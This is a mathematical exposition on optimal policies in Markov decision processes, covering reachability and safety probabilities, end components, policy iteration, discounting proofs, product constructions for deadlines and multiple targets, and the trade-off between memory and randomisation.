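The infimum is therefore 0, but no policy attains it because even the first action carries some risk. A memoryless policy takes the same risk at every step and so reaches the bad state with probability 1. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) proves for a similar process that finite memory doesn't help either, even with randomisation.

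### Staying safe for ever

If T contains the unsafe states, then 1 − w(s) is the maximal probability of staying safe forever. The theorem for the minimum implies that a memoryless deterministic policy attains this maximum from every state. We can find one by choosing, in each state, any action that maximises the expected value of 1 − w at the next state.

As Chatterjee and colleagues note, the maximal safety probability is a greatest fixed point rather than a least one. The iteration starts from 1 in every safe state and decreases, since staying safe for longer is harder. In the three-state example, the probability of avoiding t from s is at most 2/3 for one step, 5/9 for two steps and 14/27 for three, and the limit is again 1/2. The constant vector 1 from the reachability equation becomes the constant vector 0, which would mean that no state has any chance of staying safe.

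When several actions preserve the safety value, the agent can choose among them for another purpose, such as saving energy. Its choice can even depend on the history, and its probability of staying safe for ever is still the highest possible.

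## Why the maximum also requires progress towards the target

An agent in state s₀ has two actions. "Loop" stays in s₀, and "go" leads to the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead state. The agent can go only once, so the maximal probability of reaching the target is 1/2. Looping leaves the agent in a state with value 1/2, and going gives an expected value of 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2. Both actions therefore preserve the value, but a policy that always loops reaches the target with probability 0.

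Any policy that takes only value-preserving actions is optimal for the minimum, but to attain the maximum the agent must also make progress towards the target. Some memoryless deterministic policy still attains the maximum from every state, but we have to choose its value-preserving actions so that they ensure this progress.

### An equation with too many solutions

In the loop-or-go process, the Bellman equation for s₀ is

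x(s₀) = max(x(s₀), 1/2).

Every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation. The two actions tie if we use the true value, 1/2, but a larger solution such as 0.9 makes the choice of action even worse, because looping then gives 0.9 and going gives only 0.5.

Chatterjee and colleagues use this example to show that setting x to 0 in every state that cannot reach the target, a common way to make the solution unique, does not work for the maximum. It works in the earlier example with the states z, s and t, where only the number for z was free. In the loop-or-go process it fixes the number for the dead state, but s₀ can reach the target, so its number remains free.

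Some teaching texts wrongly describe the solution as unique. In his lecture notes, Katoen does so after setting the unreachable cases to 0. A handwritten caveat in the notes concerns the soundness of an iterative algorithm, not uniqueness. Baier and colleagues make the same claim and omit the proof as "rather technical". In *Quantitative Verification*, Křetínský (2021) correctly describes the maximal probabilities as the least solution.

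The claim is true for Markov chains, which have no choices. It is also true for the minimum if we set x to 0 wherever the minimal probability is 0. It can fail for the maximum because of end components. An agent can stay forever in an end component without a target state, so the minimum is 0 in all its states and the extra condition fixes x there. The maximum can be positive in these states because the agent can also leave. In the two rooms, for example, the equations for the maximum are x(p) = x(q) and x(q) = max(x(p), 0.75), and any common value from 0.75 to 1 solves them.

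Because of the extra solutions, algorithms that approach the answer from above can get stuck at a wrong value. If we start from the zero vector in the loop-or-go process and apply the Bellman operator repeatedly, the target gets the value 1 at the first application and s₀ gets its correct value of 1/2 at the second. If we start from the constant vector 1, s₀ stays at 1 however often we apply the operator. The interval iteration algorithm uses both sequences to bound the answer from below and above. The version that Chatterjee and colleagues use therefore first merges each end component into a single state and drops the actions that only move around inside it. This removes "loop" from s₀, and the equation becomes x(s₀) = 1/2.

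Linear programming needs no such preparation. Katoen and Křetínský both replace the equation with inequalities, under which x(s) must be at least the expected value of x after each action, and then minimise the sum of all x(s). For s₀ the inequalities are x(s₀) ≥ x(s₀) and x(s₀) ≥ 1/2, so the minimum is 1/2. The least fixed point satisfies the inequalities, and every vector that satisfies them is at least as large, so the linear program gives the right answer even in texts that wrongly call the solution of the equation unique.

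### Where the missing probability goes

Let v(s) be the maximal probability of reaching the target from s, and let the target be absorbing. The loss of an action in s is v(s) minus the expected value of v one step later. No loss is negative, by the Bellman equation, and the value-preserving actions are those with loss 0.

Now take any policy σ, including one that uses the history and tosses coins. If it starts in s, the expected value of v after n steps is v(s) minus the expected loss during those steps. We can also split this expected value into two parts. One is the probability of being in the target after n steps, since v is 1 there. The other is the expected value of v counted only over runs that are still outside the target. As n grows, this second part tends to a limit, which we call the leftover value, and we get

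Pr(s, σ) = v(s) − expected total loss − leftover value.

| Process and policy | Value at the start | Expected total loss | Leftover value | Probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retry-or-gamble, always retry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| retry-or-gamble, always gamble | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| loop-or-go, go at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| loop-or-go, always loop | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| loop-or-go, toss one fair coin, then either go or loop for ever | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
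| two rooms, always cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A policy attains the maximum if and only if its expected total loss and its leftover value are both 0. Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, calls a policy with no loss "conserving" and one with no leftover value "equalizing", and quotes the result that a policy is optimal if and only if it is both. That result covers general rewards, including reachability as a special case.

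Minimising the probability of reaching the target requires no condition on leftover value, because leftover value only lowers that probability.

### Constructing a policy that attains the maximum

We need a memoryless deterministic policy with no loss and no leftover value. We can avoid loss by deleting every action that is not value-preserving. At least one action remains in each state, because each state has finitely many actions and one of them attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

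Katoen begins the proof in the same way and then asserts, without an argument, that the deletion leaves the maximal probabilities unchanged. This step takes some work to prove, because the agent might be able to reach the target only by accepting a small loss at some point, and the deletion would then cut it off.

Suppose that some states with positive value are cut off, meaning that no path of remaining actions leads from them to the target. Let m be the largest value among these states, and let C be the set of cut-off states with value m. Take any state in C and any remaining action there. The states this action can lead to have no path to the target either, so each is cut off or has value 0. Their values are therefore at most m. But the action is value-preserving, so their average value is m, and each of them must have value m. The remaining actions therefore never lead out of C.

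An agent in C can thus reach the target only if it takes a deleted action. Let d be the smallest loss of any deleted action, which is positive because there are only finitely many states and actions. When the agent first takes a deleted action, it is still in C, where the value is m, so the expected value one step later is at most m − d. From then on, it reaches the target with at most that probability, even if it uses memory and randomisation. Every policy therefore reaches the target from C with probability at most m − d. If C has no deleted actions, the probability is 0. Both cases contradict m being the supremum over all policies, so no state with positive value is cut off.

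We can now define the distance of a state with positive value as the length of the shortest path to the target that uses only remaining actions. In each of these states outside the target, we choose a remaining action that leads with positive probability to a state one step closer. In all other states, we choose any remaining action. Let σ be the resulting table.

To show that σ has no leftover value, let N be the number of states and p the smallest positive transition probability in the process. From any state with positive value, the agent has a chance of at least p of getting closer at each step, so it reaches the target within N steps with probability at least pᴺ. The probability that it is still outside the target in a state with positive value after kN steps is therefore at most

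(1 − pᴺ)ᵏ,

which tends to 0 as k grows. The leftover value can't exceed this probability, so it is 0. Since σ has no loss either, it reaches the target with probability v(s) from every state s.

The value under σ is a martingale. With probability 1, the process reaches either the target, where the value is 1, or a state that can no longer reach the target, where the value is 0. The probability of reaching the target therefore equals the starting value.

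### Counting the right steps

We need to delete the losing actions before we measure distances. For example, suppose a state s has two actions. "Long way" starts a path that certainly reaches the target after three steps, and "detour" leads to a state u. In u the agent can go back to s or jump. Jumping reaches the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead state.

Both s and u have value 1, because the agent can always take the long way. "Detour" and "back" are value-preserving, while "jump" has a loss of 0.9. If we count paths that use "jump", the target is two steps from s through u, so the rule picks "detour" in s. But "back" is the only value-preserving action in u, so the agent moves between s and u forever and reaches the target with probability 0. If we first delete "jump", the shortest path from s is the long way, and the rule works.

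In a one-line proof sketch, Křetínský picks the maximising action that needs the fewest steps to reach the target with positive probability, but doesn't specify which actions may appear in those steps. Katoen measures this distance after the deletion. Chatterjee and colleagues count only steps that do not lower the expected value, in a related construction for certifying lower bounds on the maximum.

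Ties between actions don't matter in a process with no end component of positive value outside the target. A run can't stay forever among the positive-value states outside the target, so every policy has leftover value 0, and any choice of value-preserving actions attains the maximum. The retry-or-gamble process is an example.

### Breaking ties with a coin

The agent can also attain the maximum from every state by choosing actions at random instead of by distance. In each state, it picks one of the value-preserving actions, each with the same probability. This policy has no loss because it uses only value-preserving actions. If no state has more than k such actions, the agent has probability at least 1/k of picking one that may bring it closer to the target. From any state with positive value, it therefore reaches the target within N steps with probability at least (p/k)ᴺ. The rest of the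 argument is the same as for the table.

In the loop-or-go process, an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step may loop a few times, but with probability 1 it eventually goes. It then reaches the target with probability 1/2. The coin doesn't have to be fair. Any memoryless policy attains the maximum if it gives every value-preserving action a positive probability and all other actions probability 0.

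A policy whose probabilities change over time can fail, even if it always gives "go" a positive probability. Suppose the agent goes with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability that it never goes is

3/4 · 7/8 · 15/16 · … ≈ 0.578,

so it reaches the target with probability of only about 0.211. For the minimum, as we saw, such changes over time do no harm.

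With the coin, we don't need to calculate distances, but the agent may take much longer to reach the target. For example, suppose there are ten rooms in a row. "Forward" leads to the next room, or from the last room to the target, and "restart" leads back to the first room. Every room has value 1, and both actions are value-preserving in every room. A policy that follows the distances gets from the first room to the target in ten steps. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step needs ten consecutive forward moves, which takes 2¹¹ − 2 = 2,046 steps on average.

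### Ties in policy iteration

Policy iteration, the algorithm that repeatedly improves a table, must also handle ties carefully. Katoen's version may switch a state to any action that maximises the expected value of the current table's probabilities, and it stops when the table no longer changes. If the current table in the loop-or-go process is "go", its probability is 1/2 and both actions maximise the expected value, so the algorithm may switch to "loop". The probability then drops to 0. In the next round "go" has the higher expected value, so the algorithm switches back, and this may repeat forever.

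Switching only to strictly better actions avoids this problem. Let x be the vector of probabilities under the old table. The new table could do harm only by trapping the agent outside the target in a set of states where x is positive. Suppose the new table keeps the agent in a set of states outside the target for ever, and the agent visits each of them again and again. No step lowers the expected value of x, so a state with the largest x in this set can lead only to states with the same x. The agent can reach every state in the set through such steps, so x is constant on the set. A switch would have raised the expected value of x, which is impossible where x is constant, so the new table uses the same actions as the old one there. The old table therefore also kept the agent in the set for ever, and x is 0 throughout it.

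So the new table never does worse than the old one, and it does strictly better in any state where they differ. There are finitely many tables, so the algorithm stops. When it does, x solves the Bellman equation. Since v is the least solution, x is at least v, and since no policy exceeds v, x equals v. A table that allows no strict improvement is therefore optimal for the maximum, whereas for the minimum the algorithm can stop at a suboptimal table, as in the two rooms. This also proves again that some table attains the maximum.

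### A second proof, by discounting

A shorter proof of the theorem avoids ties altogether. It uses a discount factor β between 0 and 1, and counts a run that first reaches the target after n steps as βⁿ instead of 1. Equivalently, the process breaks down with probability 1 − β before each step, and we maximise the chance of reaching the target before a breakdown.

The Bellman operator for this problem multiplies the best expected value by β in every state outside the target. If two vectors differ by at most δ in each state, they differ by at most βδ after one application of the operator. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, since the operator would bring two different solutions closer together, but it leaves every solution unchanged. The solution is the best discounted success over all policies, by the earlier argument about limited numbers of steps.

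We can build a table by choosing, in each state, any action that attains the maximum in this equation. The solution then also solves the equation for that table alone. That equation too has only one solution, which is the table's discounted success. So for every β, there is a single table that does at least as well as every policy from every state.

Now let β run through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. There are infinitely many of these numbers but only finitely many tables, so some table σ is best for infinitely many of them. Let τ be any other policy, and write fₙ(σ) and fₙ(τ) for the probabilities of first reaching the target after exactly n steps from a given state. For each β at which σ is best,

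Σ βⁿ · fₙ(σ) ≥ Σ βⁿ · fₙ(τ).

As β tends to 1 through these values, the two sides tend to the undiscounted probabilities of reaching the target, so σ is at least as likely as τ to reach it. This holds for every τ and every starting state, so σ attains the maximum everywhere.

In the loop-or-go process, going at once is worth β/2 and each loop before it multiplies that value by β, so discounting makes "go" strictly better than "loop". In the retry-or-gamble process, always retrying is worth 0.4β / (1 − 0.6β) and gambling is worth 0.6β. Gambling is better if β is below 5/9, and retrying is better if it is above. This is why the proof has to let β tend to 1 instead of using a single convenient value.

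### What each proof adds

The discounting proof also covers the minimum if we take a table that minimises the discounted success for each β and reverse the inequality. The proof needs no analysis of end components and no separate argument for progress.

The first proof separates the two ways a policy can fall short, identifies the actions an optimal policy may use, and shows that choosing among them at random is good enough. The discounting proof shows only that some table is optimal.

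The two proofs may also pick different tables. Suppose the agent can take a shortcut that reaches the target with probability 0.01 and otherwise leaves it where it is, or walk to the target in exactly three steps. Both actions have value 1. The shortcut can reach the target in one step, so the distance rule picks it, although it takes 100 steps on average. With a discount factor close to 1, the discounted success of a table is roughly

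Pr(s, σ) − (1 − β) · (expected number of steps, counting only successful runs).

Discounting therefore looks at the probability first and then at the average time, and so picks the walk.

In practice, the discount factor β may have to be very close to 1. If each retry succeeded with probability 0.001 instead of 0.4, always retrying would still reach the goal with probability 1, but gambling would have the higher discounted value unless β exceeded about 0.9993. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would therefore gamble and reach the goal with probability 0.6.

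### From gambling to dynamic programming

The ideas behind the first proof come from the theory of gambling. Hordijk adapted the terms "conserving" and "equalizing" from *How to Gamble If You Must*, a 1965 book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. Two years later David Blackwell published a study of positive dynamic programming, in which all rewards are at least 0. Maximising a reachability probability is a problem of this type.

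Hordijk reports that Blackwell and Ornstein (1969), in *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies*, showed that if a positive dynamic programming problem has an optimal policy, it has a memoryless one. Hordijk extended the result to problems with both positive and negative rewards, provided that the expected total of their absolute values is finite under every policy. As a corollary, if there are finitely many states and each has finitely many actions, a memoryless deterministic policy is optimal.

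Hordijk's proof of this corollary resembles the argument that uses the smallest positive loss d. Hordijk first proves that an agent can restrict itself to actions with very small losses without lowering the supremum. In a finite process, any loss smaller than d must be 0, so the agent can restrict itself to value-preserving actions.

This breaks down if a state has infinitely many actions, even if the process has only three states. The following process adapts a counterexample of Hordijk's to reachability. The agent picks a number b between 0 and 1/2. It then reaches the target with probability b, ends in a dead state with probability b², and otherwise stays where it is and picks again. If it always picks the same positive b, it reaches the target with probability

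b / (b + b²) = 1 / (1 + b).

This is about 0.67 for b = 1/2, 0.91 for b = 0.1 and 0.99 for b = 0.01, so the supremum is 1. No policy attains it, because every positive b carries a risk of ending in the dead state, and an agent that always picks 0 never moves. The loss of action b is b², so there is no smallest positive loss. Only b = 0 preserves the value, and if we delete all the other actions, the agent can't reach the target.

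## Events that need memory, such as deadlines and several targets

The theorem about tables assumes that the run has unlimited time and that entering one target set once is enough. With a deadline or two targets to visit, the best table can do much worse than the best policy. In small processes we can calculate the difference exactly. We can remove it by adding to the state whatever the agent needs to remember.

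### A deadline of two steps

Suppose the agent in the retry-or-gamble process must reach the goal within two steps. There are only two tables. Always gambling succeeds with probability 0.6, since the first gamble settles the matter. Always retrying succeeds with probability

0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64.

A memoryless randomised policy retries with the same probability r at each step. It then reaches the goal at that step with probability 0.4r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 − 0.2r and stays in s with probability 0.6r. Its probability of reaching the goal within two steps is

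(0.6 − 0.2r) · (1 + 0.6r) = 0.6 + 0.16r − 0.12r².

The derivative, 0.16 − 0.24r, is zero at r = 2/3, where the probability is 49/75, or about 0.653.

An agent that knows how many steps are left can retry first and then gamble, which succeeds with probability

0.4 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.76.

This is the maximum over all policies, as we saw when we applied B_max twice.

The coin helps a little because it sometimes produces the best plan, "retry, gamble", but the agent needs the clock to pick that plan every time. With r = 2/3, the agent in effect draws "retry, retry" with probability 4/9, "retry, gamble" with probability 2/9 and "gamble" with probability 1/3. These plans succeed with probabilities 0.64, 0.76 and 0.6, and their weighted average is 0.653.

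A clock helps less as the deadline gets longer. For a deadline of n steps, the best policy retries n − 1 times and then gambles, and its advantage over always retrying is 0.2 · 0.6ⁿ⁻¹. This is 0.12 for two steps but only about 0.002 for ten. Without a clock, randomising already gives no benefit at three steps, because always retrying succeeds with probability 0.784, the highest of any memoryless policy. The best policy with a clock reaches 0.856.

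### Two targets

An agent at a hub can travel to a or to b. Each trip succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash, after which the agent can't move. The only action at a and at b leads safely back to the hub. We want the probability that the run visits both a and b.

With a table, the agent picks the same destination every time, so it never visits the other and succeeds with probability 0. With one bit of memory, it can go to a first and then to b, which succeeds with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. No policy does better, because every successful run includes at least two safe trips.

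Now let the agent choose a with probability p whenever it is at the hub. Once it has visited a, each further trip reaches b with probability 0.9(1 − p), crashes with probability 0.1, or returns to a with probability 0.9p, which changes nothing. The agent therefore visits b before crashing with probability 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p). The first trip reaches a with probability 0.9p. Together with the case where b comes first, this gives

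0.9p · 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p) + 0.9(1 − p) · 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

If we write u for p(1 − p), the sum simplifies to

0.891u / (0.1 + 0.81u),

which increases with u. The largest possible u is 1/4, at p = 1/2. The best memoryless randomised policy thus tosses a fair coin and succeeds with probability 81/110, or about 0.736.

The basic theorem is about entering a particular set of states, so it doesn't apply to visiting both a and b. It does apply to visiting a or b, which means entering the set {a, b}, and either table attains the maximum of 0.9 for that event.

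A clock would also work here, since the agent is at the hub at times 0 and 2 and can plan one trip for each. But a clock isn't enough if chance decides what the agent still has to do, as in the earlier process with two routes. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent through a left or a right door, and the agent then chooses a second door, left or right. It has to pass through one of each. If it doesn't remember the first door, it succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever it does, even if it has a clock and randomises. With one bit of memory, it can record the first door and always succeed.

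### Making the memory part of the state

The product construction turns such events into ordinary reachability. It has five steps:

1. Choose a finite set of memory values, a starting value and an update rule u, where u(m, t) is the new memory value when the process enters state t with memory value m.
2. Form the product, whose states are the pairs (s, m). Action a leads from (s, m) to (t, u(m, t)) with probability P(s, a, t).
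3. Let the new target contain every pair that shows that the event has occurred.
4. Apply the basic theorem to the product. This gives a table with one action for each pair.
5. Use the table in the original process. The agent starts with the starting value, updates it by the rule u and looks up the action for the current pair.

The update rule is deterministic, so each history of the original process corresponds to exactly one history of the product, and every policy for one process has a counterpart for the other with the same probability of success. The table is at least as good as every policy for the product, including those that use extra memory or randomisation. So the finite-memory policy in step 5 is at least as good as every policy for the original process. The same argument works for the minimum probability of success.

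For a deadline, the memory value is the number of steps left, or "late" once the deadline has passed. The target contains the goal paired with any memory value except "late". In the two-step example, the best table for the product lists "retry" for s with two steps left and "gamble" for s with one step left, which is the policy "retry, then gamble".

For several targets, the memory value is the set of targets that the run has visited. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, call this product the goal unfolding and write the set as a string of bits, one for each target. At the hub it gives:

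| Visited so far | Best next trip | Maximal probability of visiting both |
|---|---|---|
| neither | a or b | 0.81 |
| a only | b | 0.9 |
| b only | a | 0.9 |
| both | any | 1 |

If the agent goes first to a, the third row of the table never occurs, and the choice in the last row no longer matters. The agent then needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has visited a.

Some events depend on the order of the visits. Suppose the agent must visit a, then b, then a again. The set of visited targets can't record this order, so we use a finite automaton, which has finitely many states of its own and moves between them as it reads the states of the run. Here it needs four states, one for each number of stages completed, from zero to three, and we use them as the memory values. The maximal probability is 0.9³ = 0.729. The product can use more memory than the agent needs, since an agent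 that alternates between a and b attains the same maximum with only two memory values.

If an agent keeps its own record of these facts and we count that record as part of the state, the process is already a product, so we don't need to add memory for the analysis.

### The price of the product

A deadline of n steps multiplies the number of states by roughly n. A deadline of a million steps therefore takes only seven digits to write down, but produces about a million copies of the process to analyse. The same happens if actions take different amounts of time and the agent has a total time budget. For such budgets, Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, report an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the process and in the numerical value of the budget. They also derive from earlier work that the problem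 is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of working memory. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

With n targets, the product can have 2ⁿ copies of the original process, which is 1,024 for ten targets and over a billion for thirty. Adding ten targets to the full board game from the first section could increase its 22,500 states to about 23 million. This growth comes only from the targets, so even a large process remains manageable with three or four. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of unfolding to compare the probabilities of reaching different targets, with an algorithm that is exponential only in the number of target sets.

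No construction can avoid this growth in memory. Randour and colleagues prove this by repeating the two-door process k times. First, k fair coins send the agent through k left or right doors. Then the agent makes k choices of its own, and each must be the opposite of the corresponding coin. Each pair of doors has a "left" target and a "right" target, so there are 2k targets. The agent can visit them all with probability 1, but only if it remembers every coin, which takes 2ᵏ memory values.

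We can also bound the success probability of an agent with fewer memory values. When it starts choosing, its memory value is its only information about the coins. For each memory value, its choices can match at most one of the 2ᵏ possible sequences with certainty. If it randomises, its probabilities of matching the different sequences still add up to at most 1. With m memory values, it therefore succeeds with probability at most m / 2ᵏ. For ten coins, 1,024 values are enough to guarantee success, while 512 values give a probability of at most 1/2.

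A policy with many memory values can still be easy to run. A program needs only ten bits to keep track of 1,024 memory values, and the rule "pick the opposite" is easy to write down. Similarly, Randour points out that a policy that counts to N has N + 1 memory values, but an engineer would implement it with a single counter. Finding the policy is harder, because a general method may have to examine exponentially many pairs of states and memory values.

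The doors also show why the search is hard. Randour and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy visits all the targets with probability 1, meaning that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that polynomial working memory is enough to solve it. For the hardness, they translate logical formulas into processes. The agent chooses the values of the variables that begin with "there is", fair coins choose the values of those that begin with "for every", and each condition in the formula becomes a target. Consider

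for every y there is an x such that (x or y) and (not x or not y).

The coin makes y true or false, and then the agent chooses x. One target contains the states "x true" and "y true", and the other contains "x false" and "y false". The formula is true because x can be the opposite of y, so the agent can visit both targets with probability 1. If we change the order to "there is an x such that for every y", the formula is false. The agent must then choose x before the coin sets y, and succeeds with probability 1/2. In general, a policy that succeeds with probability 1 exists exactly if the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

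Randour and colleagues show that polynomial working memory is enough by solving the problem recursively, without writing down the whole product. For each state in a target, the algorithm first checks whether the agent can visit all the remaining targets from there with probability 1. It then checks whether the agent can, with probability 1, reach a state that passed the first check, which is an ordinary reachability problem. Each level of the recursion has at least one target fewer, so there are at most as many levels as targets. The algorithm can still take exponential time. Graf and colleagues show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete if an opponent makes some of the choices.

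### Trading memory for randomness

At the hub, the coin came close to the best policy but did not match it. How close it comes depends on the risk of a crash. If each trip crashes with probability c, one bit of memory gives a probability of (1 − c)² and the fair coin gives

(1 − c)² / (1 + c).

| Risk of a crash per trip | One bit of memory | Fair coin, no memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
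| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.736 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Without crashes, even a biased coin replaces the memory completely. If the agent chooses a with probability p, the probability that it misses b on all of its first n trips is pⁿ, which tends to 0 for every p below 1. Katoen uses a process of this kind to show that tables are not enough. Under either table, the agent visits both targets with probability 0, while under a policy that alternates, it visits both with probability 1.

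The agent still takes longer without memory. With a fair coin, it needs three trips on average to visit both places, instead of two. With ten places and a random choice for each trip, it needs about 29 trips on average instead of ten. An agent that chooses deterministically needs ten memory values to visit all ten places, because it always picks the same place for a given memory value.

Random choices can replace memory here because the agent can retry without risk. The hub, a and b form an end component, so an agent that chooses at random will visit all of them again and again. The agent can't crash at the two doors either, but it passes each door only once, so it can't correct a wrong guess.

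This idea works for every event that depends only on what happens infinitely often. Chatterjee (2007), in *Optimal Strategy Synthesis in Stochastic Müller Games*, gives some states a colour and describes such an event by a list of sets of colours, called a Müller objective. A run meets the objective if the set of colours it visits infinitely often is on the list. Examples are "visit both a and b infinitely often" and "visit a infinitely often but b only finitely often". Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, proved that in a Markov decision process every Müller objective has an optimal policy that is memoryless and randomised.

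We can see why from de Alfaro's result that runs settle into end components. An end component is good if the set of its colours is on the list. Apart from runs with total probability 0, a run can meet the objective only if it settles into a good end component. The agent therefore first maximises its probability of reaching a good component, and it can use a table to do this. Inside the component, it picks each of the component's actions with equal probability, so it stays there for ever and visits every state in it infinitely often.

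Good components may overlap, and a memoryless policy can follow only one of them in each state. We put them in a fixed order and let the agent follow the first one that contains the current state. If this component overlaps with an earlier one, the agent's random choices eventually take it into the overlap, where it switches to the earlier one. It can only switch to earlier components, so it switches finitely often and ends up in a single good component.

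This also explains the difference between two results that Gerlach and colleagues list. Deciding whether a policy can visit all targets at least once with probability 1 is PSPACE-hard, but deciding whether it can visit all of them infinitely often with probability 1 takes polynomial time. In the second problem, it doesn't matter which targets the agent has already visited. We compute the maximal end components, keep those that contain a state from every target set, and check whether the agent can reach one of them with probability 1.

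In *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, Dantam and Mayr (2026) study agents that must keep their average reward per step above 0 and also meet a parity condition. A parity condition assigns each state a whole number and requires the highest number that the run visits infinitely often to be even. In a Markov decision process, deterministic policies may need exponentially many memory values to attain the maximum for this combined objective, while randomised policies need no memory.

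A small example shows where the exponential comes from. A machine earns 1 for every step of work. It must also go for inspection infinitely often, and each inspection costs 10. (In terms of parity, working has the number 1 and inspection has the number 2.) One table works for ever and is never inspected, and the other goes for inspection at every opportunity and loses money. A deterministic policy must work for at least 11 steps between some of its inspections, and it needs 12 memory values to count them. A coin can do the same job. If the machine goes for inspection with probability ε whenever it has the choice, its expected reward for each choice is

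(1 − ε) · 1 − ε · 10 = 1 − 11ε,

which is positive for any ε below 1/11. If an inspection costs a million, the deterministic policy needs more than a million memory values. The randomised one can toss 20 fair coins at each step and go for inspection only if they all land heads.

The trade depends on the exact requirement. Suppose that work earns nothing and the average reward only has to be at least 0. The machine can meet both requirements by going for inspection less and less often, for example at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A finite-memory policy cannot do this, even if it randomises, because going for inspection infinitely often would mean doing so at a positive average rate, which would make the average reward negative. Dantam and Mayr note that objectives of this kind can require infinite memory.

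Randomisation also can't replace memory when a single early mistake is fatal. Imagine a robot that must make infinitely many trips without ever letting its battery fall below zero. Each trip uses ten units of charge, and each step at the charger adds one. A robot that counts ten charging steps before every trip is always safe. If it decides at random when to leave, it may leave too early on the first trip and let the battery fall below zero. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) shows that randomisation can't replace memory for such energy objectives, even without an opponent. With an opponent, randomisation can't replace memory for some Müller objectives either, and *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) characterises those for which it can.

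### A test for when a table is enough

Gimbert's *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes* gives a sufficient condition for a table to be optimal, which lets us identify some objectives that don't need memory. The condition applies to any payoff φ that assigns a number to each infinite sequence of colours and whose expected value the agent wants to maximise. To maximise the probability of an event, we let φ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

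The payoff has to have two properties. It is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning never changes it:

φ(uv) = φ(v)

for every finite sequence u and infinite sequence v. It is submixing if a mixture of two sequences never has a higher payoff than both of them. To mix two sequences, we cut each into finite pieces and take the pieces alternately, keeping their order:

φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁…) ≤ max(φ(u₀u₁…), φ(v₀v₁…)).

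Gimbert proves that if a payoff has both properties, then in every finite Markov decision process a single table attains the maximal expected payoff from every state.

The payoff for visiting a set A infinitely often is prefix-independent, because removing a finite beginning removes only finitely many visits. It is also submixing, because if a mixture contains infinitely many visits to A, at least one of its two parts does too. A table is therefore optimal.

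The payoff for visiting both A and B infinitely often is still prefix-independent, but it isn't submixing. The sequences a, a, a, … and b, b, b, … both have payoff 0, but mixing them can give a, b, a, b, …, which has payoff 1. Tables do fail for this event, as the hub without crashes shows.

The hub also illustrates how Gimbert's proof works. The proof takes a state with more than one action and divides its actions into two groups. If a run returns to this state infinitely often, we can cut it into round trips and sort them by the group of their first action. The run is then a mixture of two sequences, each using only one group. If the payoff is submixing, the mixture can't be better than both parts, and Gimbert shows that the agent can give up one of the groups without lowering its maximal expected payoff. We repeat this until each state has only one action left. At the hub, the run that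 alternates between a and b splits into one part that visits only a and another that visits only b. Neither part satisfies the event with two sets, so the agent can't give up either action.

Ordinary reachability isn't prefix-independent, because the removed prefix may contain the only visit to the target. But if we make the target absorbing, reaching it once is the same as being in it infinitely often, and the condition holds. It also holds for the opposite event, being in the target only finitely often, so Gimbert's theorem implies both halves of the basic theorem. Making the targets absorbing doesn't help with "visit both", since the agent would get stuck in the first one it reaches.

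The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Discounted rewards are not prefix-independent, because early rewards count for more, yet a table is optimal for them. Gimbert shows that the long-run average reward and the parity condition each satisfy this sufficient condition. Their combination does not, because in the inspection example a sequence of only work fails the parity condition and a sequence of only inspections has a negative average, but a mixture with enough work meets both requirements.

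Because the parity condition passes, the product construction also works for events that no finite part of a run can settle, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". For a large class of these events, the ω-regular ones, a finite automaton can read the run and accept it exactly if the automaton's states meet a parity condition. In the product with this automaton, some table attains the maximum, and this table is a deterministic policy with finite memory for the original process. Randomisation becomes necessary only if the agent must meet thresholds on several probabilities at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that the agent may then need both randomisation and memory.

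## Requirements that need randomisation

An agent in a state s has to choose once between two actions. Its choice leads to one of three absorbing states, t₁, t₂ or dead:

| Action in s | Probability of t₁ | Probability of t₂ | Probability of dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Suppose the agent must reach t₁ with probability at least 0.6 and t₂ with probability at least 0.35. "Left" misses the threshold for t₂ and "right" misses the one for t₁. Memory can't help, because there is only one choice to make. If the agent goes left with probability λ, it reaches t₁ with probability 0.3 + 0.6λ and t₂ with probability 0.6 − 0.5λ. The first threshold requires λ ≥ 1/2 and the second requires λ ≤ 1/2, so the agent must choose each direction with probability 1/2.

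For a single probability, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a randomised one. Here "left" does better than the coin on t₁ and "right" does better than it on t₂, but neither does as well as the coin on both.

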